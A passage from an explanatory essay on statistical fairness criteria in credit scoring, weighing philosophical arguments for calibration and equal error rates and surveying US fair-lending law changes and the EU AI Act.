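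The earlier example with three score bands shows when this happens. With a single cut-off, the lender approved 600 of the 1,000 applicants in Group B, and 510 of them repaid. The TPR was 72% in Group B and 94% in Group A. To raise Group B's TPR to 94%, the lender could approve another 320 people from the bottom band, half of whom would repay.

If repaying a loan adds 60 points to a borrower's score and defaulting subtracts 120, the original 600 loans raise Group B's average score by about 20 points. Adding the extra 320 loans reduces that gain to about 10 points, which leaves the group better off than with no loans but worse off than under the single cut-off. If defaulting subtracts 240 points instead, the original loans raise the average by 9 points, but with the extra loans it falls by about 20.

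Extra loans do not always have this effect. With a gain of 60 points and a loss of 120, a loan raises the borrower's expected score whenever the chance of repayment is above 67%, while the lender in the example needs a 75% chance to break even. Lending to people between those two figures would lose the lender money but raise the group's average score. Equal opportunity can therefore help or harm a group in the long run, depending on how risky the additional borrowers are and how much a default damages their credit.

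## Moral arguments for each criterion

If fairness requires both sufficiency and separation, then almost every lender treats someone unfairly, because groups rarely repay at exactly the same rate. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues that people accept this conclusion too quickly. A conflict between two statistical measures is a moral dilemma only if both track something that matters morally, and Long thinks only calibration does. Other philosophers and legal scholars disagree, or think the answer depends on how people use the score.

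### The same score, the same chance

Any lender that predicts imperfectly exposes applicants to the risk of a mistake. On Long's account, a fair lender gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it exposes to that risk when it sets its cut-off. The worse it is to refuse a good borrower, the lower the cut-off should be. If a mistake is equally bad for members of every group, the lender should use one cut-off for all.

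A miscalibrated score defeats this, because a single cut-off then works like two. Long imagines a judge who detains every defendant with a risk score of eight or more. Suppose that 80% of white defendants who score eight would reoffend, but only 60% of black defendants who do. At that score, the judge needlessly jails 40% of the black defendants and 20% of the white defendants. The effect is the same as using accurate scores and openly setting a lower cut-off for jailing black people.

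In the linked American credit records, black people repaid less often than white or Asian people with the same score. A lender with a single cut-off therefore requires a higher chance of repayment from white and Asian applicants. On Long's view, that is unfair to them unless a mistaken refusal does more harm to black applicants. Long allows that the harm can differ, and a refusal may well be worse for someone with no savings and no relatives to borrow from. The case for a lower cut-off for black applicants would then rest on that harm, and would be just as strong if the groups repaid equally often.

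Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, objects that a score's meaning bears on what a lender should believe about an applicant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the lender does. This shows that calibration cannot be all there is to fairness, and Long agrees. The lender that scored people by neighbourhood had calibrated scores and still treated good borrowers badly. But beliefs guide decisions, so a lender with false beliefs about one group will tend to treat that group's members better or worse than the lender intends.

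### Unequal error rates from equal treatment

Long's main argument against equal error rates begins with a caving trip that is unsafe for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers don't know people's heights, so they measure strides and exclude everyone with a long one. Men and women with the same stride are equally likely to be too tall. In Long's figures, the organisers wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go and 40 of the 80 men who are.

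The error rate is 50% for men and 20% for women because men are taller on average. The organisers never considered anyone's sex. To equalise the rates, they would have to consider sex, excluding some women while admitting men who were just as likely to be too tall.

Long then asks whether people in the group with more errors have a complaint. In Long's example, a teacher marks 30 papers from each of two sections of a course. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. In both sections, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct.

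| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers given a B | 10 | 20 |
| Of which deserved an A | 2 | 4 |
| Papers that deserved an A | 20 | 10 |
| Share of those given a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, an A student in Section 2 who got a B, complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as an A student in Section 1. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper the same way there. Long argues that members of a group have no complaint of unfairness if they have no reason to prefer another group's treatment.

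On these figures, 90% of the As in Section 1 were correct, but only 60% of those in Section 2. A teacher who applied one standard to both sections could produce this pattern if Section 2 had more borderline papers, but so could a teacher who was harsh on Section 2's best students. The figures alone don't show which happened, so Long's argument works only if we already know that the standard was the same.

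The argument also works better for essays than for credit files. Moving Filbert to another section leaves his paper unchanged, but a borrower who had grown up in another group might have a different file, perhaps with higher card limits. A reliable black borrower may therefore have good reason to wish for the file that a similar white borrower would have. Long could answer that any unfairness lies in how the file came about, and that the lender has only read it correctly.

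Equalising error rates can also hurt the group it is meant to help. Long imagines officials who give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. To equalise error rates, they would have to set a higher risk threshold for black people, who have a higher rearrest rate in the data. Some black people would then miss out on money that white people with the same risk still received.

### People, coins and rooms

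In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) tests eleven proposed criteria with one thought experiment. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor uses the labelled chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%. Hedden considers this predictor perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms, and no other method would predict better.

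If heads stands for repayment and a prediction of heads for approval, Hedden's figures for 20 people in each room give the following rates.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |

The predictor violates independence, separation and both forms of predictive parity, although the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria, it satisfies only calibration by group. Hedden concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. These ten include predictive parity as well as separation, so the example supports sufficiency for the score but not for the decision.

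Hedden cautions that breaking one of the ten criteria may still be evidence of unfairness, and that passing the test doesn't prove that calibration is necessary for fairness. The rooms also differ from races or sexes because they have no history of oppression and do not affect anyone's coin.

The coin example also differs from lending because each label contains everything anyone could know about the coin. Room B has more errors because its coins are harder to predict, and no further investigation would help. A lender with thin credit files could often learn more, for example by collecting rent records. Applicants with thin files can therefore complain that the lender has exposed them to avoidable mistakes, even if it reads the existing files perfectly.

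The example also shows that calibration can conflict with ignoring group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone in Room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in Room B has one with a 30% chance. Only a predictor that uses the room can be calibrated for both rooms. Hedden is inclined to give up the rule against using group membership in such a case.

### Equal predictive values as the only formal test

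*Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (Hinsch, 2026) argues that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictions are equally reliable in every group. For a lending decision, this means equal PPV and equal FOR, the criterion that Hedden's predictor violates. Hinsch previously favoured a criterion based on error rates but now calls that a mistake.

The argument is based on what the lender knows, which is only the applicant's file and its own prediction. TPR is the chance of approval for someone who will repay, but a lender that knew who would repay would not need a score. Given what the lender does know, the chance that it is wrong about a refused applicant is the FOR. A gap in TPR could come from a biased model or from different base rates, and Hinsch says one has to check the predictive values to tell which.

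Predictive values are also ambiguous. In Hedden's rooms example, the PPVs are unequal even though the base rates are equal and the predictor is unbiased. In the earlier example with three score bands, equalising PPV meant refusing people in Group B while approving everyone in Group A who was equally likely to repay. Hinsch allows some deviation from exact equality, but this does not explain why a lender should treat equally risky applicants differently. The argument is more convincing for calibrated scores than for yes-or-no decisions.

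Hinsch's criterion has an advantage over calibration. If PPV and FOR are each equal across groups, and PPV is higher than FOR, a group can have a lower approval rate only if it has a lower base rate. A calibrated score with a single cut-off doesn't guarantee this, as the coin example shows.

Hinsch also worries about "fairness shopping". If regulators accept several incompatible criteria, a company can choose whichever suits its business. Agreeing on a single criterion would prevent that, but this does not by itself favour equal predictive values.

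### The reliable borrower's complaint

The moral argument for separation is that people who would repay should have the same chance of refusal whichever group they belong to. In the lending example used for the proofs, a lender with equal PPV and FOR refused good borrowers in Group 2 four times as often as those in Group 1. A borrower in Group 2 who would have paid every instalment on time could lose the loan because her file resembles those of people who default, and her group contains more of them. Under separation, some good borrowers would still be refused, but at the same rate in both groups.

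Long thinks this intuition comes from cases where the decision-maker knows who qualifies but can't accept them all. Suppose the caving organisers know that 50 men and 100 women are short enough, but have only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each person a 20% chance of missing out, so men and women would have equal error rates. Similarly, a lender that knew who would repay, but could not afford to lend to them all, should give them equal chances. Real lenders don't know who will repay, so to approve more of Group 2's good borrowers using the same information, they have to lower that group's cut-off, which also lets in more people who will default.

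A borrower might answer that she knows she will repay, even if the lender doesn't know it. Hinsch considers a similar case, an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb. The passenger can work out his own risk of a false alarm from the error rate, while the security staff must allow for the possibility that he is lying. Hinsch denies that the staff must always act on what the passenger knows. He adds that loan applicants are usually uncertain themselves about whether they will repay, and that the bank may even be able to predict it better than they can.

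That answer is good for an individual lender but weaker for a legislature choosing rules for all lenders. Legislators know that some applicants in each group will turn out to be reliable, and they can care how a rule treats those applicants without being able to name them. Under certain conditions, equal error rates are equivalent to envy-freeness, an economic standard under which nobody would prefer the treatment another group receives.

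Kozodoi and colleagues recommend separation for credit scoring. They see the social goal as equal opportunity for financial well-being, and note that lenders can hurt applicants both by refusing loans they would repay and by granting loans they cannot repay. Equal approval rates would give more unaffordable loans to the group with more defaults. Separation lets approval rates differ, but gives good borrowers in each group the same chance of a loan, and bad borrowers the same chance of a loan they cannot repay. They think separation would be the wrong criterion where approval is always good for the applicant, as with college admission.

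One objection to sufficiency is that it allows a lender to refuse good borrowers more often in one group. Another is that ordinary training tends to produce it anyway, so adopting it as a goal would mostly endorse current practice. The first objection holds only if unequal error rates are unfair, which is the point in dispute. The second shows that sufficiency requires little of lenders, although American credit scores do not satisfy even this criterion.

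Their argument from costs is also incomplete. Separation does not specify how many mistakes of each kind a lender should make, and a lender that approves everyone satisfies it. The cut-off, rather than equality between groups, determines how the lender weighs an unaffordable loan against a lost opportunity.

### What unequal error ratios indicate

Hellman looks at the balance between false positives and false negatives within each group, using the example of a medical test given to 100 "Greens" and 100 "Blues". The example also works for loans if sickness represents a coming default and a positive test represents a refusal.

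| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would default | 60 | 16 |
| Refused, would repay | 20 | 5 |
| Approved, default | 6 | 22 |
| Approved, repay | 14 | 57 |
| Good borrowers refused | 59% | 8% |
| Bad borrowers approved | 9% | 58% |

PPV and FOR are almost the same in both groups. But the share of good borrowers who are refused is more than six times the share of bad borrowers who are approved among the Greens, and about a seventh of it among the Blues. It looks as if the lender would rather refuse a good Green than approve a bad one, and has the opposite preference for Blues.

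A lender can produce this pattern without any such preference, because only 34% of the Greens would repay, compared with 62% of the Blues. Even Hedden's coin predictor has unequal ratios. Hellman accepts that unequal ratios do not amount to unfairness, but treats them as a reason to suspect unfairness. The data may be biased, or the lender may be compounding an earlier injustice. An auditor who finds such a gap should therefore investigate before changing the cut-offs.

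Hellman's preferred remedy is better prediction, which can include using race to decide which other facts to rely on. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending among white people but not among black people. If so, a model that used race could give housing no weight for black defendants and make fewer mistakes about them.

### The case that separation is counterproductive

Baer and colleagues reject separation more firmly than Hellman rejects predictive parity. They use the loan model described earlier to show that a prediction based on the interest rate alone violates separation, even though the rate contains no information about race.

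Separation can fail even when a lender makes every decision by tossing a fair coin. Suppose the toss gives each borrower a low or a high rate, and the lender labels the low-rate loans "safe". In Group 1, 90% of borrowers repay at the low rate and 80% at the high rate. In Group 2, the figures are 80% and 50%. Half of each group gets the safe label, but 53% of Group 1's repayers have it, compared with 62% of Group 2's. The high rate causes more defaults in Group 2, so a larger share of its repayers had the low rate.

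To satisfy separation in this model, the lender has to adjust scores by race and add random noise to the forecasts for groups whose credit ratings are more informative, so that those forecasts become as inaccurate as the rest. Baer and colleagues call such procedures counterproductive.

They also answer a common argument for separation, that a perfect prediction would satisfy it. Some of what determines repayment, such as a later illness, is unpredictable, so the best possible forecast is the applicant's true chance of repaying. That forecast generally violates separation. They suggest requiring instead that people with the same true chance get the same treatment whatever their group. This standard is hard to check because nobody knows an applicant's true chance.

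Separation works better when the evidence is a consequence of the thing predicted. Suppose an advertiser wants to reach programmers and knows who visits a website for programmers. If male programmers visit it as often as female programmers, and male non-programmers visit it as often as female non-programmers, a prediction based on visits satisfies separation. Lenders are rarely in this position, because the events in a credit file come before the new loan.

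The criticism assumes that race affects repayment only through the credit rating. In another version of the model, race lowers people's ratings but has no effect on whether they repay. Comparing each applicant with others of the same race then removes the bias without losing accuracy. This result supports correcting a faulty rating, but it does not support requiring equal error rates when the groups repay at different rates.

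### When calibration matters

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue against seeking a single answer. They adopt the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. Roughly, a decision maker discriminates if it treats people worse because they belong to a socially important group, and many such acts would leave members of that group worse off. Acting from hostility or a belief in the group's inferiority can also meet this last condition. Whether using a miscalibrated score is discriminatory therefore depends on how it affects people.

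In one example, Ann and Bob use a service that predicts how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1 to each of them, watching one they dislike is worth -1, and not watching is worth 0, so they should watch a film whenever the chance of enjoying it is above 50%. Ann's scores are accurate, but Bob's are not. Because he doesn't know this, he watches some films he will probably dislike and misses others he would probably enjoy. If the service gives women accurate scores and men inaccurate ones, it leaves men worse off than women.

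Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose men and women mistakenly watch the same number of films, but men have a 10% chance of liking each of theirs and women have a 40% chance. Men then lose an average of 0.8 per film, and women lose 0.2.

In the second case, a judge uses "high risk" and "low risk" labels that have equal error rates for men and women but are not calibrated across the two groups. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person jailed who would not have reoffended, and none for anyone else. Men and women who would not reoffend then suffer the same average harm, so on these assumptions the judge does not discriminate.

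Credit scores can play both roles. Someone who checks a score before deciding whether to apply for a mortgage is in Bob's position, and scores that are too low for one group will discourage some of its members from applying. A refused applicant is more like the defendant, because someone else makes the decision.

The second case depends on whom one compares, as Loi and Heitz acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose good borrowers make up 80% of applicants in one group and 60% in another, and a lender refuses 10% of the good borrowers in each. It then wrongly refuses 8% of all applicants in the first group and 6% in the second. To equalise the harm per applicant, it could refuse 13.3% of the second group's good borrowers. Equal TPR is therefore the right measure only if one should compare good borrowers with other good borrowers, rather than one whole group with the other.

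### Who bears the cost of each mistake

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of decision makers, such as profit, instead of those of disadvantaged groups. Kasy recommends studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, between and within groups. For loans, that means counting the harm to borrowers who default and to applicants the lender refuses.

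In Group B of the three-band example, equalising PPV took loans away from 300 people with an 80% chance of repaying, whereas equalising TPR gave loans to another 320 people with a 50% chance.

Suppose a default hurts a borrower twice as much as a repaid loan helps. Both changes then hurt the group, because equal PPV removes loans that were good for it on balance and equal TPR adds loans that are bad for it. The same is true whenever a default does between one and four times as much harm as a repaid loan does good. If the ratio is lower, equal TPR helps the group, and if it is higher, equal PPV does. A lender therefore cannot tell which criterion protects a disadvantaged group without estimating how much defaults hurt people.

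This calculation treats everyone in the group as having a shared interest. Equal TPR benefits the 160 extra people who repay but harms the 160 who default, who end up with damaged credit and may lose a car. All of them were willing to take the risk when they applied, which is some reason to let them, though a weaker one if the lender had better information about their chances than they did.

The 320 extra loans also reduce the lender's profit from $156,000 to $92,000. If the lender recovered the difference from everyone who repaid, each would pay about $43 more, including reliable borrowers in Group B. Separation can therefore help some good borrowers get loans while making others pay for other people's defaults.

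### Repayment gaps and earlier injustice

Defenders of separation can argue that a group's lower repayment rate is a product of injustice. If past discrimination left the group with less wealth, its members have less to fall back on when they lose a job. A lender that refuses them because of the resulting defaults adds another disadvantage, and Hellman worries about this kind of compounding.

The evidence on repayment gaps supports part of this argument. Income and wealth account for less than half of the gaps, and growing up in a place where more people repay appears to make a person more likely to repay as an adult. Nobody chooses their parents' wealth or their childhood home. Someone from a place where fewer people repay deserves no blame if they would repay, and someone who defaults partly because of their background may deserve less blame than they otherwise would.

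Being less to blame for a default does not make a borrower more likely to repay, however. An unjust cause of default is a reason for someone else to bear the cost, but that may not be the lender, and an unaffordable loan would be poor compensation. Hedden compares the problem with congestion charges, which reduce traffic but can fall hardest on poor drivers. A city could exempt poor drivers, but it might do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, a government could leave credit scores accurate and deal with unequal wealth directly.

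A government loan guarantee would be one way to help more people from poorer groups qualify for loans. In the three-band example, the lender loses $600 on a default and needs a 75% chance of repayment to break even. If the government covered half of that loss, the lender would need only a 60% chance. Taxpayers would carry part of the risk, but borrowers who defaulted would still suffer the consequences.

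Hedden admits that such policies may be politically impossible, and that there can then be good reason to change even a fair predictor. Hinsch also separates fair procedure from distributive justice, and asks whether a scoring system's burdens are proportionate. A narrow focus on past borrowing may be too hard on young people who have not yet had credit. A low score for moving house often does more damage to someone with little income or education than to a well-paid professional. Hinsch thinks that how much of this burden to accept is ultimately a political decision.

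### Whether default measures creditworthiness

Every argument so far assumes that the record of who repaid is accurate. Long and Hellman stress that COMPAS predicts rearrest, which depends on the police as well as the defendant. Hellman cites *Craig v. Boren*, a 1976 case in which Oklahoma defended a higher drinking age for men by pointing to arrests for drunk driving. Justice Brennan suspected that the police arrested reckless young men while reckless young women were "chivalrously escorted home".

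Missed payments leave a clearer record than crimes do, but lenders still have some discretion. Suppose two borrowers lose their jobs. One has a bank manager who rearranges the loan before a payment is late, and the other gets a default on file. If lenders offer such help more often to one group, the records will exaggerate the difference in reliability between groups. Long proposes correcting a biased measure, since equal error rates calculated from bad records would have the same bias.

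A harder problem arises when the terms of a loan affect repayment. For example, two groups of 1,000 people might have identical finances, so that 900 people in either group would repay at a 10% interest rate, but only 800 would at 20%. If a lender wrongly believes that Group 2 is riskier and charges it 20% while charging Group 1 10%, Group 2 will default twice as often, and the lender's records will appear to justify the higher rate.

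Scores of 0.90 for Group 1 and 0.80 for Group 2 would be calibrated by group. Separation would not protect the 100 people in Group 2 who defaulted only because of the price, since they count as bad borrowers in the records. The lender could satisfy either criterion on these data and still treat Group 2 unfairly.

The model used by Baer and colleagues excludes this problem by assuming that the interest rate affects repayment but is unrelated to race. Real lenders set rates partly by credit score, and average scores differ by race. The population records suggest that loan prices are not the main source of the gaps among young adults, but their effect could still be large for particular loans.

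A lender could reduce the problem by predicting how each applicant would repay on the same terms, instead of how similar people repaid on the terms they got. This requires evidence from similar borrowers who received different interest rates for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as in a randomised trial of rates. The lender in the example would then find that the two groups were equally reliable at 10%, and because their base rates would no longer differ, the apparent conflict between sufficiency and separation would disappear.

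## What lending law allows and tests

Federal law forbids American lenders to base a credit decision on an applicant's race or sex, so they could not act on most of these arguments even if they accepted them. The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, income from public assistance and the exercise of consumer credit rights. The act covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", so it applies to prices as well as approvals. The Federal Reserve Board wrote the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over most of the responsibility for them in 2011.

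The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rules out most methods for satisfying either criterion exactly. The rules that satisfied each criterion on the 2003 credit data treated racial groups differently, and the model that Coots and colleagues recalibrated used race and gender directly.

Under the ban, a lender may not lower the cut-off for black applicants to approve more of those who would repay. It also may not lower black applicants' scores to reflect the higher delinquency rate that Bakker and colleagues found among black people with the same score. It can still use a race-blind score with one cut-off for everyone, but in the American credit records such a score satisfies neither sufficiency nor separation.

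ECOA bars scoring systems from using race, but a statistically sound system may use age as long as it does not count old age against an applicant.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A lender commits disparate treatment if it treats applicants differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact is a claim that a neutral policy falls more heavily on one group without adequate justification, and it does not require proof of intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employment case.

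The Federal Reserve Board added the idea to Regulation B in 1977 under the name "effects test". According to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official commentary warned that applicants could challenge even neutral factors in a credit scoring system. A case under the effects test had three steps:

1. The applicant showed that a practice had a disproportionately negative effect on a protected group.
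2. The lender could answer that the practice met a legitimate business need.
3. The applicant could still win if another practice would meet that need as well with a less unequal effect.

### What the adverse impact ratio measures

The usual statistic for the first step is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Under the "four-fifths rule", a guideline from employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

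A ratio of 1 means equal approval rates, so this is a test of independence with some tolerance. The table applies it to the earlier lending example, in which 80% of Group 1 and 60% of Group 2 would repay.

| Decision rule | Approved, Group 1 | Approved, Group 2 | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity (PPV 90%, FOR 40%) | 80% | 40% | 0.50 |
| Perfect prediction | 80% | 60% | 0.75 |
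| Separation (TPR 90%, FPR 20%) | 76% | 62% | 0.82 |
| Independence | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |

A lender that foresaw every default would satisfy both sufficiency and separation but still fall below the four-fifths threshold. The separation rule passes only because it mistakenly approves a fifth of the would-be defaulters in each group. Group 2 has more of them, so these mistakes raise its approval rate more. A lender that chose carefully in one group and by lottery in the other could have a ratio of 1 if it approved the same share of each.

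### The creditworthiness defence

Repayment becomes relevant at the second step. The old commentary gave the example of a minimum income requirement for an overdraft, which might exclude women and minority applicants more often than others. The lender could probably keep the requirement if income were demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

In the three-band example, a single cut-off approved 90% of Group A and 60% of Group B, a ratio of 0.67. The lender could reply that the applicants it refused repaid only half the time in both groups, while it needed 75% to break even. This argument relies on sufficiency, meaning that a given score corresponds to the same repayment rate in each group.

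However, the defence does not require sufficiency. A lender has to show that its score predicts repayment, but not that people with the same score repay equally often in every group. A score like VantageScore 4.0 could therefore meet a business need without satisfying sufficiency.

A lender whose scores satisfy sufficiency can still lose at the third step. The lender that scored everyone by neighbourhood approved 80% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2, a ratio of 0.25. Its scores were calibrated by group, and it could show that neighbourhood predicted repayment. But a score based on credit files would have approved half of each group and more than doubled expected profit. An applicant who could prove this would have a strong case.

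This step helps an applicant less when credit files are thin, because the applicant then has to find another source of information, such as rent records, and show that it would serve the lender equally well.

### Whether lenders must equalise error rates

ECOA does not require equal error rates, and neither did the effects test. An applicant might have tried to show a disproportionate effect by comparing refusal rates only among people who would have repaid, which amounts to a test of equal opportunity. Selective labels would have made this hard to prove, because lenders don't observe whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

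A lender that wanted to narrow a gap in TPR could not set a separate cut-off for each race, but it could look for a race-blind model with a smaller gap. For example, it could compare several models of similar accuracy, or neutralise a single variable as Hurlin and colleagues did. These methods can reduce the gap but are not guaranteed to close it.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Bank supervisors acted first. On 14 July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, removed references to disparate impact from its examiners' handbook, OCC's *Fair Lending* (2023). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation did the same in August and now looks only for disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from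 FDIC exam manual* (2025), a notice for bankers.

The CFPB published its changes to Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. The new text reads, "The Act does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". This interprets the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) itself, so the CFPB is telling courts as well as lenders that the statute never allowed claims based on the effects test.

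The CFPB argues that ECOA lacks the wording about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on in other statutes. The Federal Reserve Board had based the effects test only on legislative history, chiefly a 1976 Senate report under which courts could consider the effects of a creditor's practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule, answers in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled ECOA on *Griggs* and later amended it several times without removing the effects test. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA supports the test. The CFPB's point about the wording is serious, but nearly 50 years of consistent practice is a serious consideration against it.

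Under the new commentary, neutral criteria are still illegal if a lender intentionally designs or applies them as proxies to help or harm a protected group. A bank that used ZIP codes in its score to exclude black applicants would break the rules, but a bank that arrived at the same score by carelessly leaving out important predictors would not, even though the refused applicants would be no better off.

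The wording also refers to helping a group, so a lender that picked a race-blind model because it approved more of one group's good borrowers might face a claim that it had designed a proxy. The wording doesn't settle the question, and the uncertainty may discourage lenders from looking for fairer models.

The CFPB also narrowed the main exception to the ban on using group membership. ECOA permits "special purpose credit programs" for people who would otherwise be refused or offered worse terms, and lenders could base eligibility on race or sex. These programs were the nearest thing in American law to a lower cut-off for a disadvantaged group. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies, but the requirements for nonprofit programs did not change. In August, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged such programs, as Volkova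 (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, followed on 7 August 2026, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. In its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, the FTC says it will not pursue disparate impact "in any context" but will continue to bring disparate-treatment cases under ECOA. It argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so businesses can protect themselves only by balancing their decisions by race.

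The approval ratios in the table partly support this, since even a perfect predictor fails the four-fifths rule. But a low ratio was only the first step in a case under the effects test, and a lender with an accurate score had a defence. The FTC replies that the defence often gives little protection in practice. Most of the commentary it cites is about employers, who may find it harder than lenders to show that a requirement predicts performance.

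The FTC also criticises inferring race from surnames and addresses, because this has high error rates for minorities. Researchers share this concern, but the errors often hide gaps between racial groups, as they did in VantageScore's ZIP code test.

### The lawsuits and the remaining claims

Two lawsuits challenge the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in the federal court in Massachusetts. That suit challenges the end of disparate impact, the limits on special purpose credit programs, and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). News coverage up to early December shows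 no ruling in either case. The National Fair Housing Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during its case, so the rule remains in force.

Applicants can still sue under ECOA themselves, but for a disparate-impact claim they would have to persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies. A court is therefore not bound by the CFPB's reading, and it would not have been bound by the old version of Regulation B either.

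Mortgage applicants are in a stronger position. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home purchase loans and other loans secured on a home, allows disparate-impact claims. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own regulation on such claims, but the Court based its decision on the statute.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the rules depend largely on the state. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, though not all of these statutes cover disparate impact. It describes California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. The FTC acknowledges that its policy does not override state law, so a lender operating nationally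 may still need to calculate approval ratios.

These changes reduce the pressure to approve groups at similar rates, but they do not require lenders to meet separation or sufficiency. The law still bans the group-specific rules that lenders would usually need to meet either criterion.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Lenders may use such systems if they meet certain duties. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) explains that a company that develops a scoring system, or substantially modifies one, is responsible for risk management, data quality, technical documentation and an assessment that the system complies. A bank that only uses the system must monitor it and provide human oversight. Fines can reach €15 million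 or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside the duties for years, but if regulators count routine retraining as a significant change, retraining the model would end its exemption.

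The AI Act requires developers to look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but it does not specify a fairness measure such as equal PPV, equal error rates or a minimum approval ratio. Developers must describe in the technical documentation how they measured potentially discriminatory effects, but they can choose the measure. One company could report that people with the same score repay equally often in each group, and another that its error rates are equal across groups. Hinsch's worry about "fairness shopping" therefore applies unless the standards eventually specify a measure.

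European discrimination law also covers neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. This rule is similar to the effects test and also sets no required error rate.

The EU has made it easier to test for bias than the United States has. Since July 2026, developers and users of AI systems may exceptionally process sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets out the conditions:

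- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the purpose.
- The company must restrict access and re-use, and protect the data with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Nobody outside the company may have access to the sensitive data.
- The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- It must record why it needed the data.

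With this information a lender could compare repayment rates at each score, or approval rates among borrowers whose later repayment it can observe. The lender would have to keep the data long enough to see who repaid, which is two years for a score like VantageScore's. The ban on outside access would make it hard for independent researchers to check the results or link them to census records, as Bakker and colleagues did in the United States.

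Permission to test a score with sensitive data does not include permission to use that data in the score. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive prohibits the use of sensitive personal data in creditworthiness assessments, according to lecture slides by Muller. A European lender could therefore discover that the same score corresponds to different default rates for different ethnic groups, but it would have to try to correct this using other data in the credit file.
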